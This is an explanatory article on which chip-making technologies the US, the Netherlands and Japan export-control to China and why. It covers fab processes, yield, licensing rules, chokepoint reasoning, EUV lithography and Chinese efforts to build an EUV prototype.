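# Which chip-making technologies are export-controlled, and why

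## How an advanced chip is made and how an export control works

Export controls on chip-making technology require a company to get a government's permission before it sends certain machines, software, components or know-how abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan apply such controls to China. The controls target the technology used to make the most advanced chips, including those that train and run artificial intelligence, and leave much of the trade in older equipment unrestricted.

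Machines account for most of the cost of a chip factory (a "fab"). *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts their share at 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. Many machines cost $5–10 million each, and the most expensive costs nearly $400 million.

### From design file to finished package

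An AI accelerator is a processor built for the huge volume of repetitive arithmetic in AI. One example is Nvidia's Blackwell, which the research group Epoch AI describes as two large computing dies and eight stacks of memory in one package. A die is a single rectangle of silicon with a complete circuit on it. People use "chip" for both the bare die and the finished package. The computing dies are logic, meaning circuits that calculate, and the stacks are memory, meaning circuits that only hold data.

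Nvidia designs accelerators and other chips but owns no factory, which makes it a "fabless" company. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny electrical switches that make up a chip's logic. They send the resulting file to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. China's leading foundry is SMIC, and its most important customer for AI chips is Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of accelerators. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips.

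Manufacturers use the file to make masks, also called reticles, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A mask can look quite different from the pattern it prints, because engineers deform it on purpose to cancel out the distortions of the printing process (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*).

The other starting material is the wafer, a polished disc of silicon, usually 300 mm across, that will hold many copies of the same die. The factory now puts the wafer through a cycle that it repeats for layer after layer.

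1. **Deposition.** A machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the wafer. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the main suppliers.
2. **Lithography.** A coating of light-sensitive "resist" goes on top, often from a Tokyo Electron machine. A lithography system then shines light through the mask, shrinks the image and focuses it on the resist, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates this step. Its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest layers and its deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines the coarser ones.
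3. **Etching.** In the common type of resist, light makes the exposed areas soluble. A developer washes them away, and gases or chemical baths then eat into the film wherever the resist has gone. Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials lead here too. At some layers another machine fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts.
4. **Cleaning and inspection.** The factory strips the leftover resist, washes off residue and checks the result. KLA, an American firm, sells most of the machines that look for defects and measure whether each pattern has the right size and lies in the right place.

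A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must align with the one below with nanometre precision. Engineers call this alignment overlay. Going from design to mass production can take up to four months. Small errors compound over many steps. If a wafer went through 1,000 steps and each left 99.9% of the remaining dies intact, only 37% would survive to the end. Chips are therefore made in cleanrooms, where a cubic metre of air may hold at most ten particles between 100 and 200 nm in size and none larger. The same volume of air in a modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles.

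After the last layer, the factory tests the dies electrically and a diamond saw cuts the wafer apart. Engineers call everything up to this point the front end and what follows the back end.

The back end is fairly simple for an ordinary chip but more complicated for an AI accelerator, whose processor sits idle if it can calculate faster than its memory delivers data. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is trying to catch up. The packaging plant sets the HBM stacks beside the logic dies on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, with thousands of short connections between them. The interposer also lets designers combine logic dies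 to get around a size limit. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, so a single logic die can't exceed about 850 mm², as Epoch AI notes. Blackwell's designers wanted more area than that, so they joined two dies.

### Nodes, pitch and yield

Chipmakers sort their processes into generations called nodes, with names such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". The number once referred to a real dimension, but for decades it has been a marketing label, and nothing on a 3 nm chip has to measure three nanometres. TSMC, for example, describes its "4nm" process as an enhanced version of its 5nm one.

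Pitch and transistor density are more informative measures. Pitch is the distance from one line, or one transistor gate, to the same point on the next, so a smaller pitch means a tighter pattern. Transistor density is the number of transistors in a square millimetre. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's N3P process, a 3 nm-class node, reaches roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production reaches 113 million.

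Density says nothing about how many of the dies work. That share is the yield, and the simplest formula for it is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The reasoning is short. If defects land on the wafer at random, a die of area A collects A × D of them on average, and the probability that it collects none at all is exp(−A × D). Area sits in the exponent, so a die eight times as large has the small die's yield raised to the eighth power.

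To see how harsh that is, suppose the small die measures 1 cm², about the size of a phone processor, and the large one 8 cm², close to the maximum. Suppose also that one factory has a defect density of 0.1 and a worse one 0.5. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm², and the count below ignores the partial dies lost at the edge.

| | Small die (1 cm²) | Large die (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a wafer | 707 | 88 |
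| Yield at D = 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| Working dies at D = 0.1 | about 640 | about 40 |
| Yield at D = 0.5 | 61% | 1.8% |
| Working dies at D = 0.5 | about 430 | 1 or 2 |

The worse factory loses about 39% of its phone chips and nearly all of its AI chips. Its figure of 0.5 is plausible, since Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, treats anything below 0.5 as usually good.

In practice, the formula underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects cluster, so more dies have none, and designers of big processors include spare blocks so that they can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip. Even so, larger dies have lower yields. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Its successor, the 950, depends much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve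 yield. By the formula, at an assumed 0.5 defects per cm², yield would rise from 3.6% to 13.5%, giving almost four times as much usable silicon from each wafer. However, the smaller dies leave less room for arithmetic circuits in each package.

Defect density also falls with practice. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* presents TSMC data showing that it dropped significantly on four successive nodes as production ramped up. So a factory that can't get the right tools starts with a worse process and has fewer wafers to learn from.

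Packaging has its own yield, and failures are expensive because they can ruin working logic dies and memory together. The yield for TSMC's largest AI packages is above 98%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the Numbers*.

### The parts of an export control

Most of the terms used in chip controls are American, because the US rules reach furthest. The Dutch and Japanese governments run their own licensing systems, and a company that has satisfied one government's rules must still satisfy any others that apply.

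Suppose a company in California wants to sell a $10 million etching machine to a chip factory in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It has authority over the machine only if the machine is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies that phrase to everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now, so the machine is covered. This gives BIS jurisdiction, but most goods subject to the EAR can go to most places without a licence.

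**A listed item.** Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a classification number (ECCN) and a technical description. If the etcher's specifications match an entry that BIS controls for China, the company needs a licence, whoever the customer is.

**A listed buyer.** Suppose the etcher is an older model that the company could normally ship freely. The company should next check whether the customer is on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports need a licence. Huawei and SMIC are both on it. Customers are matched by name, and historically a legally separate subsidiary that wasn't itself listed didn't inherit its parent's restrictions, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. BIS has written a rule to extend the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but has suspended it.

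**A forbidden end use.** Even if neither the machine nor the buyer is on a list, the company needs a licence if it knows that the machine will help to make chips at a Chinese factory that produces "advanced-node" chips, a category that BIS defines by technical thresholds. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* applies this rule to any item subject to the EAR, including a plain vacuum pump. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. For chip-making equipment on the control list, a company also needs a licence if it can't tell whether the factory makes advanced chips. "Production" here excludes back-end work (assembly, testing and packaging) that leaves the chip's technology level unchanged. BIS can also tell a company, by letter or orally, that a particular sale needs a licence.

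**The licence.** The company applies to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also take part in the review, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The reviewers' starting policy matters most. For a Chinese-owned factory under the end-use rule, it is normally a "presumption of denial", which means the licence is refused unless the applicant can justify an exception. If the Shanghai factory belonged to a company from the US or certain allied countries, the same application would have a presumption of approval. Case-by-case review falls between the two and is available, for example, when a foreign machine outside US control does the same job. A presumption of denial comes close to a ban, but officials can relax it without changing the list of controlled goods. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*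 (2026) did this for certain chips by moving them to case-by-case review.

Export controls can still apply after a licensed tool is delivered. If the Shanghai factory later sells the etcher to another firm in the city, the sale is an "in-country transfer" and can need authorisation, as the original export did. One commenter warned BIS that some Chinese foundries resell equipment, or whole production lines, to makers of military products. BIS (2023) acknowledged the concern and pointed to the existing licence requirements and to the staff that equipment makers usually keep on site.

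Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a **deemed export**. For example, if someone at the Californian company shows the etcher's unpublished design drawings to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China. The company needs a licence only if sending the drawings to China would need one, and lawful permanent residents of the United States are exempt, according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. The controls don't cover published papers or open patents.

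Controls on deemed exports have affected chips less than one might expect. The Commerce Department inspector general's memorandum *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* criticised BIS for leaving deemed exports out of a central licence requirement for advanced computing and chip-making items.

**The de minimis rule.** If the etcher is instead made in Malaysia by a Malaysian company and shipped to Shanghai from there, it is no longer in the United States or of US origin, but it may contain American parts. BIS claims jurisdiction if controlled US content exceeds 25% of the machine's value, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, normally only parts that would themselves need a licence to go to China count, at fair market value. Under this rule, a $10 million machine is covered if it contains $3 million of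 such parts, but not if it contains $2 million. For some advanced chip tools bound for China, including certain etchers, the threshold is zero, so one American chip of a listed type in the control electronics is enough unless an exclusion applies.

**The foreign direct product rule.** Even if the Malaysian company removes every American part, its etching machine may still be subject to the EAR, because this rule depends on how the company made the machine. A foreign-made item must be the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also meet a condition about where it is going or who will receive it, which varies between versions of the rule. For the etching machine, a destination in China can meet that condition. The version for advanced chip tools also covers a machine that merely contains a chip from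 such a plant. Nearly every modern chip factory in the world uses American tools, and an etching machine would be hard to build without a chip.

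## Why these technologies were chosen

### What governments said

Most of today's controls on chip-making tools date from 7 October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) gives mainly military reasons. BIS said China was using supercomputers and AI to make faster and more accurate military decisions, improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It gave the example of China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, that US officials believed supported work on nuclear explosives. BIS also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens.

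BIS already restricted Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes, but those rules generally applied only if the person knew about the forbidden use. BIS argued that such knowledge is hard to get in China, whose policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector. It therefore restricted China's ability to make advanced chips at all, rather than only stopping sales to the Chinese military. A year later, BIS added that China aims to field a military by 2027 that could deter the United States from intervening in a crisis over Taiwan.

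Three weeks before the 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a broader aim for the United States, which was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*). This replaced the earlier "sliding scale" policy, under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies.

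Under the older policy of keeping China a fixed number of generations behind, a two-generation lead would have let China buy 10 nm tools when the best factories were at 5 nm, and 5 nm tools once they reached 2 nm. If the limit instead stays where it is, the gap grows each time the leading factories advance. The older policy had lasted for decades. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to at least 2002, when a US government review described a policy of selling advanced equipment to trusted allies and older equipment to China.

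The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. Both governments had China in mind but did not name it, according to an interview in the defence magazine War on the Rocks. They and the United States acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than forty states coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. New Wassenaar controls need consensus, and IAPS notes that Russia is a member. BIS said the matter was too urgent to wait.

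### Where the line falls

BIS also had to define the chips it wanted to stop. Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese factory counted as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or at a 16/14 nm node or below;
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less;
- NAND memory with 128 layers or more.

A planar transistor lies flat in the surface of the silicon, while a non-planar one rises above it. The most common non-planar type is the FinFET, whose gate wraps three sides of an upright silicon fin. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NAND is the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, and manufacturers build it upwards in layers.

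Node names are vague, and the test of transistor shape makes up for that. A commenter told BIS that the names had no consistent technical meaning, and that techniques such as double patterning let a tool meant for larger features print smaller ones. In 2023 BIS tied the term "technology node" to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap. It is much easier to check whether a transistor has a fin, because the fin is visible under an electron microscope.

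BIS says it targets smaller nodes because their chips run faster, use energy more efficiently and store more data. Every shrink brings these gains, so they can't explain why BIS drew the line at 16/14 nm instead of 28 or 7. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) is more helpful. The paper, written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and published 21 months before the rule, compared four possible lines. In the table below, immersion lithography means printing through a film of water.

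| Controls begin at | Tools needed at or below the line | Cost of chips still allowed, against 5 nm | Projected Chinese market for tools below the line, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mostly immersion lithography | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | Immersion lithography essential | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | EUV lithography essential | Less than 2 times | None |

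If the export-control line were drawn at 16 nm, China's remaining chips would cost about five times as much as the best ones, and toolmakers would lose $1.1 billion of sales instead of $7.5 billion. Factories also need new kinds of tools at 16 nm, so regulators would have specific items to list. Khan thought a line at 28 or 16 nm would last better than one at 45 nm, and that one at 5 nm would achieve too little except as a fallback. SMIC was already making a few 14 nm chips by then, so a line at 16 nm came too late to prevent that production but could stop it from expanding.

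BIS's later explanations are similar to Khan's reasoning, though BIS may not have followed it. In 2023 it said that, with limited exceptions, factories use the newly listed tools only to make logic chips on the advanced side of the line. It set the NAND threshold at 128 layers to leave out memory that was easy to buy on the open market.

### What makes a good chokepoint

Think tanks developed the case for aiming controls at chokepoints in papers published from 2020 onwards. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* cites three of them, the first by Khan and Carrick Flynn on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Khan uses "chokepoint" to mean an input that advanced chips require and only the United States and its allies can supply.

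For a control to work, the suppliers must be few and their governments must cooperate, because otherwise the buyer will go elsewhere. American, Dutch and Japanese firms together hold more than 90% of the market for chip-making equipment, according to CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*. Khan advised against controlling an item unless every producing country joins in and China can't make it. BIS has used a similar test. Its controls on one type of dry etching equipment ended in 2015 because countries outside Wassenaar were selling it. In 2023 BIS brought etching controls back, but for atomically precise machines that only Wassenaar members make.

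A replacement must also take a long time to develop. EUV lithography is the extreme case. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to commercialise it, according to IAPS. Khan expected China to need at least a decade.

A controlled input should matter mainly for advanced chips. Lithography machines are closely tied to particular nodes, and a factory that can't get the right ones has little reason to buy the other tools for the same production line. Many of those other tools work at several nodes, so Khan suggested deciding by destination, granting licences for factories within the permitted limit and refusing them for the rest.

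Finally, controls are easier to enforce on goods that are large, easy to count and dependent on the seller's engineers. Chip-making machines fill rooms and break easily, and their makers usually help to install them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) similarly argues that governments can detect AI hardware, deny access to it and measure it more easily than they can data or algorithms. Design software is much easier to copy, and Khan, who worried about piracy, treated controls on Chinese chip designers' software as a backup. In 2021, Khan also found no precedent for diverting chip-making equipment within China. That now looks too optimistic, since IAPS reports that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies, which can obscure a machine's real user, to get older but still capable lithography machines.

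Raw silicon wafers do badly on most of these tests. Chips can't be made without them, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists them with EUV machines as inputs that governments could restrict. But much the same blank wafer can become AI processors or chips for cars, so it's hard to tell how one will be used. Factories go through thousands of wafers, and a box of them is easy to ship. CSIS notes that China dominates the production of solar-cell equipment, which is similar to wafer equipment but less sophisticated, so China would also have a head start on replacements. A ban would therefore affect ordinary chips as much as advanced ones and give Chinese wafer makers a captive market.

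BIS told a commenter that its end-use rule does not cover the production of basic wafers, although American wafers bound for an advanced-node factory need a licence, as any other American item would. Barnett and colleagues have a different purpose, which is to consider a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. If rival states all took part, there would be fewer outside suppliers to worry about.

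Even if lithography is the best chokepoint, Khan saw two advantages in controlling other chip-making tools as well. First, China could spend billions a year developing a single missing machine, but replacing every kind of tool at once would be far harder. The second advantage was diplomatic. The United States doesn't make EUV or immersion lithography machines, so a lithography-only policy would have put the cost on the Dutch and Japanese while American toolmakers kept selling.

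### Why machines as well as chips

A chip-making machine adds to output for as long as it runs, whereas a shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of computing power. The better factory in the earlier yield example gets about 40 working large dies from each wafer. With enough tools to process 1,000 wafers a month, it could make 40,000 dies a month, or 240,000 two-die accelerators a year. Over ten years, it would make 2.4 million. A government that blocked a shipment of 240,000 accelerators but allowed the tools to be exported would offset only one year of that production.

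Controls on tools also make controls on chips more effective. If China can't make advanced chips, it has to import them from the United States, South Korea or Taiwan, and CSET argues that those three can then refuse to sell to the Chinese military and other users of concern. If only chips were banned, Chinese customers would look for a local supplier, and Chinese factories could still buy the machines they needed to supply them.

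Khan thought tool controls would also do less commercial damage. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the roughly $15 billion a year China spent subsidizing its chip industry. Lost tool sales should be mostly temporary, because the world needs about the same number of chips wherever the factories are, and factories elsewhere would buy the machines instead. Khan therefore wanted sales of chips for peaceful commercial use to continue. BIS was stricter and restricted the most advanced chips for all of China.

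But tool controls work slowly, because machines already in China can run for years and buyers who expect a ban can stock up. CSIS thinks stockpiling is the most likely explanation for a surge in Chinese purchases. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another equipment maker, said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Delaying a tool control can therefore add years of chip production.

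BIS also restricts the sale of listed parts to Chinese companies that make chip-making tools, even if the tools are for older chips, because a Chinese tool industry would eventually undermine the other controls.

### Objections

Many companies complained that the same tools make ordinary chips. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, and some showed that it was too broad. One entry covered a type of tungsten equipment that factories had used at 90 nm and above for more than two decades, and another covered cobalt equipment in wide use at 65 nm. BIS narrowed the first entry and dropped the second. In many entries it also replaced "capable of" with "designed for", so that a tool would no longer be controlled merely because someone could make it do more than intended. BIS refused to exempt parts for Chinese makers of older tools, saying that many tools work at any node.

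Those changes help factories that make older chips, but not a company that wants an ordinary phone processor from a Chinese FinFET line, because that line could also make AI chips. BIS again cites military-civil fusion, arguing that a narrower rule won't work if nobody can reliably separate civilian from military production. That argument is reasonable for AI and weapons simulation, which need huge amounts of computing, but weaker for weapons themselves. Sullivan boasted that sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, which shows that the sanctions hurt but also that an army can keep fighting with very ordinary chips.

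Beijing complains that security is a pretext for holding back a commercial rival. Lamb (2022), in an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, accused Washington of an "ideological Cold War mentality". American sources give the complaint some support. Sullivan described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", and CNAS, another Washington think tank, recommends slowing China's technological advances as one of the main objectives of US chip policy. Khan warned against using export controls for purely economic ends, but counted new factories in the United States and allied countries as a benefit.

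However, the controls are an odd way to favour American toolmakers. They cost those companies sales, and CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that they push Chinese factories towards Chinese and other foreign suppliers. The United States also didn't try to stop the whole trade. CSIS calculated that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). China already wanted to replace foreign tools before the controls began. In a 2015 roadmap, its government called for domestic EUV machines before 2030. Even so, the two motives can't be completely separated, because advanced chips serve both armies and economies. A policy of keeping the largest possible lead in them will hold back Chinese industry whatever its purpose.

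China has chokepoints of its own, and Khan warned in 2021 that it might respond by restricting gallium, which goes into some specialised chips, or rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as magnets and in some chip-making steps. The United States got 80% of its rare-earth imports from China, which processed almost all the world's supply, including ore from California. Khan found it somewhat reassuring that after China briefly curbed rare-earth exports in 2010, other producers expanded and China's share of primary production fell from 97% to 71% by 2018. Gallium seemed only a moderate risk, since most chips use silicon and producers elsewhere could raise their output.

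The warning has proved more accurate than the reassurance. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023, and in 2025 it restricted sales of rare earths and permanent magnets to the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) describes the 2025 restrictions as a threat to the production of cars and many other important goods. New mines had not solved the problem, because China had meanwhile made the world more dependent on its refineries. The commission blames the US government for failing to prepare in the 15 years after the first warning.

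Rare-earth refining passes two of the main tests for a chokepoint: China dominates it, and other countries need years to build replacements. Khan advised keeping chip controls narrow and tied to security to give China less reason to retaliate. This might help, but China would still have the refineries. China's 2025 rare-earth curbs also came during a wider tariff dispute, so narrower chip controls might not have prevented them.

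## Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

ASML is the only company that sells machines for printing chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Optics helps explain why the machines matter so much and why China has not yet developed a replacement.

### Wavelength and resolution

Light spreads out when it passes through a fine pattern, so the image blurs. The finest pattern that a single exposure can print is given by

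smallest half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and k1 is a number that covers the rest of the process, such as the resist and the angle of illumination. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. It equals the sine of the cone's half-angle multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies just above the wafer. In air or a vacuum it can't exceed 1. Water has a higher refractive index, which lets immersion machines reach 1.35.

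Engineers can lower k1 with better resists and illumination, but never below 0.25. Evenly spaced lines on a mask split the light into several beams. The sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/pitch, so finer lines spread the beams further apart. The optics must collect at least two beams, because the beams have to overlap on the wafer to reproduce the lines. At the finest possible pitch, two neighbouring beams enter at opposite edges of the optics, where the sines differ by 2 × NA. Since λ/pitch can't exceed 2 × NA, the pitch is at least λ/(2 × NA), and the half-pitch is at least 0.25 × λ/NA.

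Factories work somewhat above this floor. The last column below assumes a k1 of 0.30.

| | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 42.9 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 12.3 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 7.4 nm |

The tightest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip has a half-pitch of about 20 nm. An EUV machine can print that in one exposure, while an immersion machine needs several. Chris Mack, a lithography expert quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, says that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper when four or more would be needed.

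The High-NA machines are ASML's newest. Samsung and TSMC committed to using them in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). But their wider cone of light reduces the depth of focus, which shrinks with the square of NA, so the wafer has to be positioned almost three times as precisely. The machines also expose only half the usual area at once. This is awkward for makers of big AI processors, because it cuts the largest die from about 850 mm² to about 430 mm² unless the factory stitches two exposures together.

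### Inside the machine

Almost every material, including air and glass, absorbs light of 13.5 nm, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. The resulting machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML took in €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each.

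To produce EUV light, the machine shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber and hits 50,000 of them a second with laser pulses, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. A first pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma reaches about 200,000 °C and gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers some of this light and directs it to the intermediate focus, the point where it leaves the source and enters the rest of the machine.

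The laser has to hit every droplet, and the source has to run for long periods in a factory that operates continuously. Each shot also throws tin towards the collector mirror, where even a thin coating would absorb the light, so a flow of hydrogen protects the mirror. According to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, ASML spent more than 20 years developing its light source with Trumpf, a German laser maker, and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013.

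The mirrors come from Zeiss, another German company. Ordinary polished metal barely reflects EUV light, so Zeiss coats the mirrors with up to 100 alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers' thickness is chosen so that these reflections reinforce one another. Even so, a good mirror loses about 30% of the light. If the light bounces ten times between the intermediate focus and the wafer, less than 3% of it arrives (0.7 to the tenth power). The mirrors' shape must also be accurate to a small fraction of the wavelength, and a single mirror can take months to make. "Even ASML could not build an EUV machine without Zeiss," Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told the Korea Herald.

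The mask is also a mirror, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. A flaw buried in its reflective layers can spoil every die it prints. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make most of the blanks that manufacturers turn into masks. A thin membrane called a pellicle can keep dust off the pattern, but it has to withstand intense light while absorbing very little of it.

ASML's own specialities include the stages that carry the mask and wafer, and the integration of all these parts. Its current standard machine can process 230 wafers an hour, and a model planned for 2027 should reach 260, according to *光刻机巨头CEO，发声* (黄, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. At 230 an hour, the machine has about 16 seconds to load each wafer, expose roughly a hundred separate areas and align each one to within nanometres.

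Speed also depends on the power of the light source, because the resist needs a fixed dose of light and halving the power doubles the exposure time. Weak sources delayed EUV for years. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but its customers' first commercial chips made with EUV came only in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). IAPS's €6 billion research figure covers most of that period. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once dominated lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market.

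### How the ban began

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. No new law was necessary because the Wassenaar control list, which the EU and the United States both copy into their own lists, already covered machines that expose wafers using light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. ASML therefore needed a Dutch licence for any sale to China, and it had one for a single machine. The licence expired in 2019 and the Dutch government didn't renew it. The newsletter writer kdwalmsley, in *Chip Wars Update*, puts the value of the lost sale at $150 million and says that a US intelligence report had described the sale as a security risk to both countries.

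The ban began as a decision about one licence, but it mattered a great deal because it came early enough to leave China with no stock of EUV machines to fall back on. By contrast, China bought hundreds of DUV machines before the rules on them tightened.

The US list also had a smaller gap in its coverage of masks. An older entry covered masks for certain controlled chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) extended this in September 2024 to EUV masks for other integrated circuits. The new entry, 3B001.q, covers masks made from the multilayer blanks that were already on the list, with or without a pellicle. Exporters need a licence for every destination, although an exception covers countries with equivalent controls. Applications for China face a presumption of denial. The bureau also restricted the software and know-how for making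 the masks, including deemed exports to newly hired Chinese engineers, but employees who already had access could keep it.

BIS's stated reason is that masks are critical components for EUV lithography. A mask is of little use without an EUV machine, so the rule probably has little effect for now. It will matter more if China gets a machine working, because Chinese engineers would then have to make EUV masks themselves or find a foreign supplier willing to break the rules.

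China can also put pressure on ASML's supply chain. According to kdwalmsley, an opinionated source, Beijing placed export controls on a German company that used Chinese rare earths to make coating materials for ASML. News headlines that kdwalmsley lists in *(Video) Chip Wars Update* are consistent with this. They describe Chinese controls on 14 European entities as retaliation for EU sanctions, and report in October 2026 that the EU was about to lift a sanction on a Chinese firm to save an ASML supplier.

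### The American query of June 2026

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senior ASML executives of concerns that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. Officials said they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related components and transport equipment to China, but declined to show it (Loizos, 2026, *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*). Verdict reported that the Commerce Department has not commented on whether it has evidence of a complete machine in China. At the time, members of Congress were promoting the MATCH Act, which would also ban sales of immersion machines to China.

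ASML denied both claims. It said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). Many in the industry were also sceptical of the American claim. The machines travel in large cargo planes and need extensive installation, calibration and servicing (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). One would therefore be hard to lose, and even harder to run without ASML's help.

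Components are easier to hide than a complete machine. Reuters had reported six months earlier that a Chinese EUV project was salvaging parts from older ASML machines and buying from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the buyer. ASML's denial covers only what ASML itself shipped, so it could be true even if parts from its machines or suppliers have reached a Chinese laboratory.

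### The Shenzhen prototype

That project is China's most serious attempt at a complete machine. According to two people with knowledge of it, a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly an entire factory floor. By December 2025, when Reuters published its account, the prototype had generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

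The team includes former ASML engineers, some of them working under false names. Since 2019, China has offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses that start at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–$700,000). One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Reuters's sources thought reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Controls on machines don't stop this kind of transfer, and ASML's confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. ASML won an $845 million judgment against one former engineer in 2019, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

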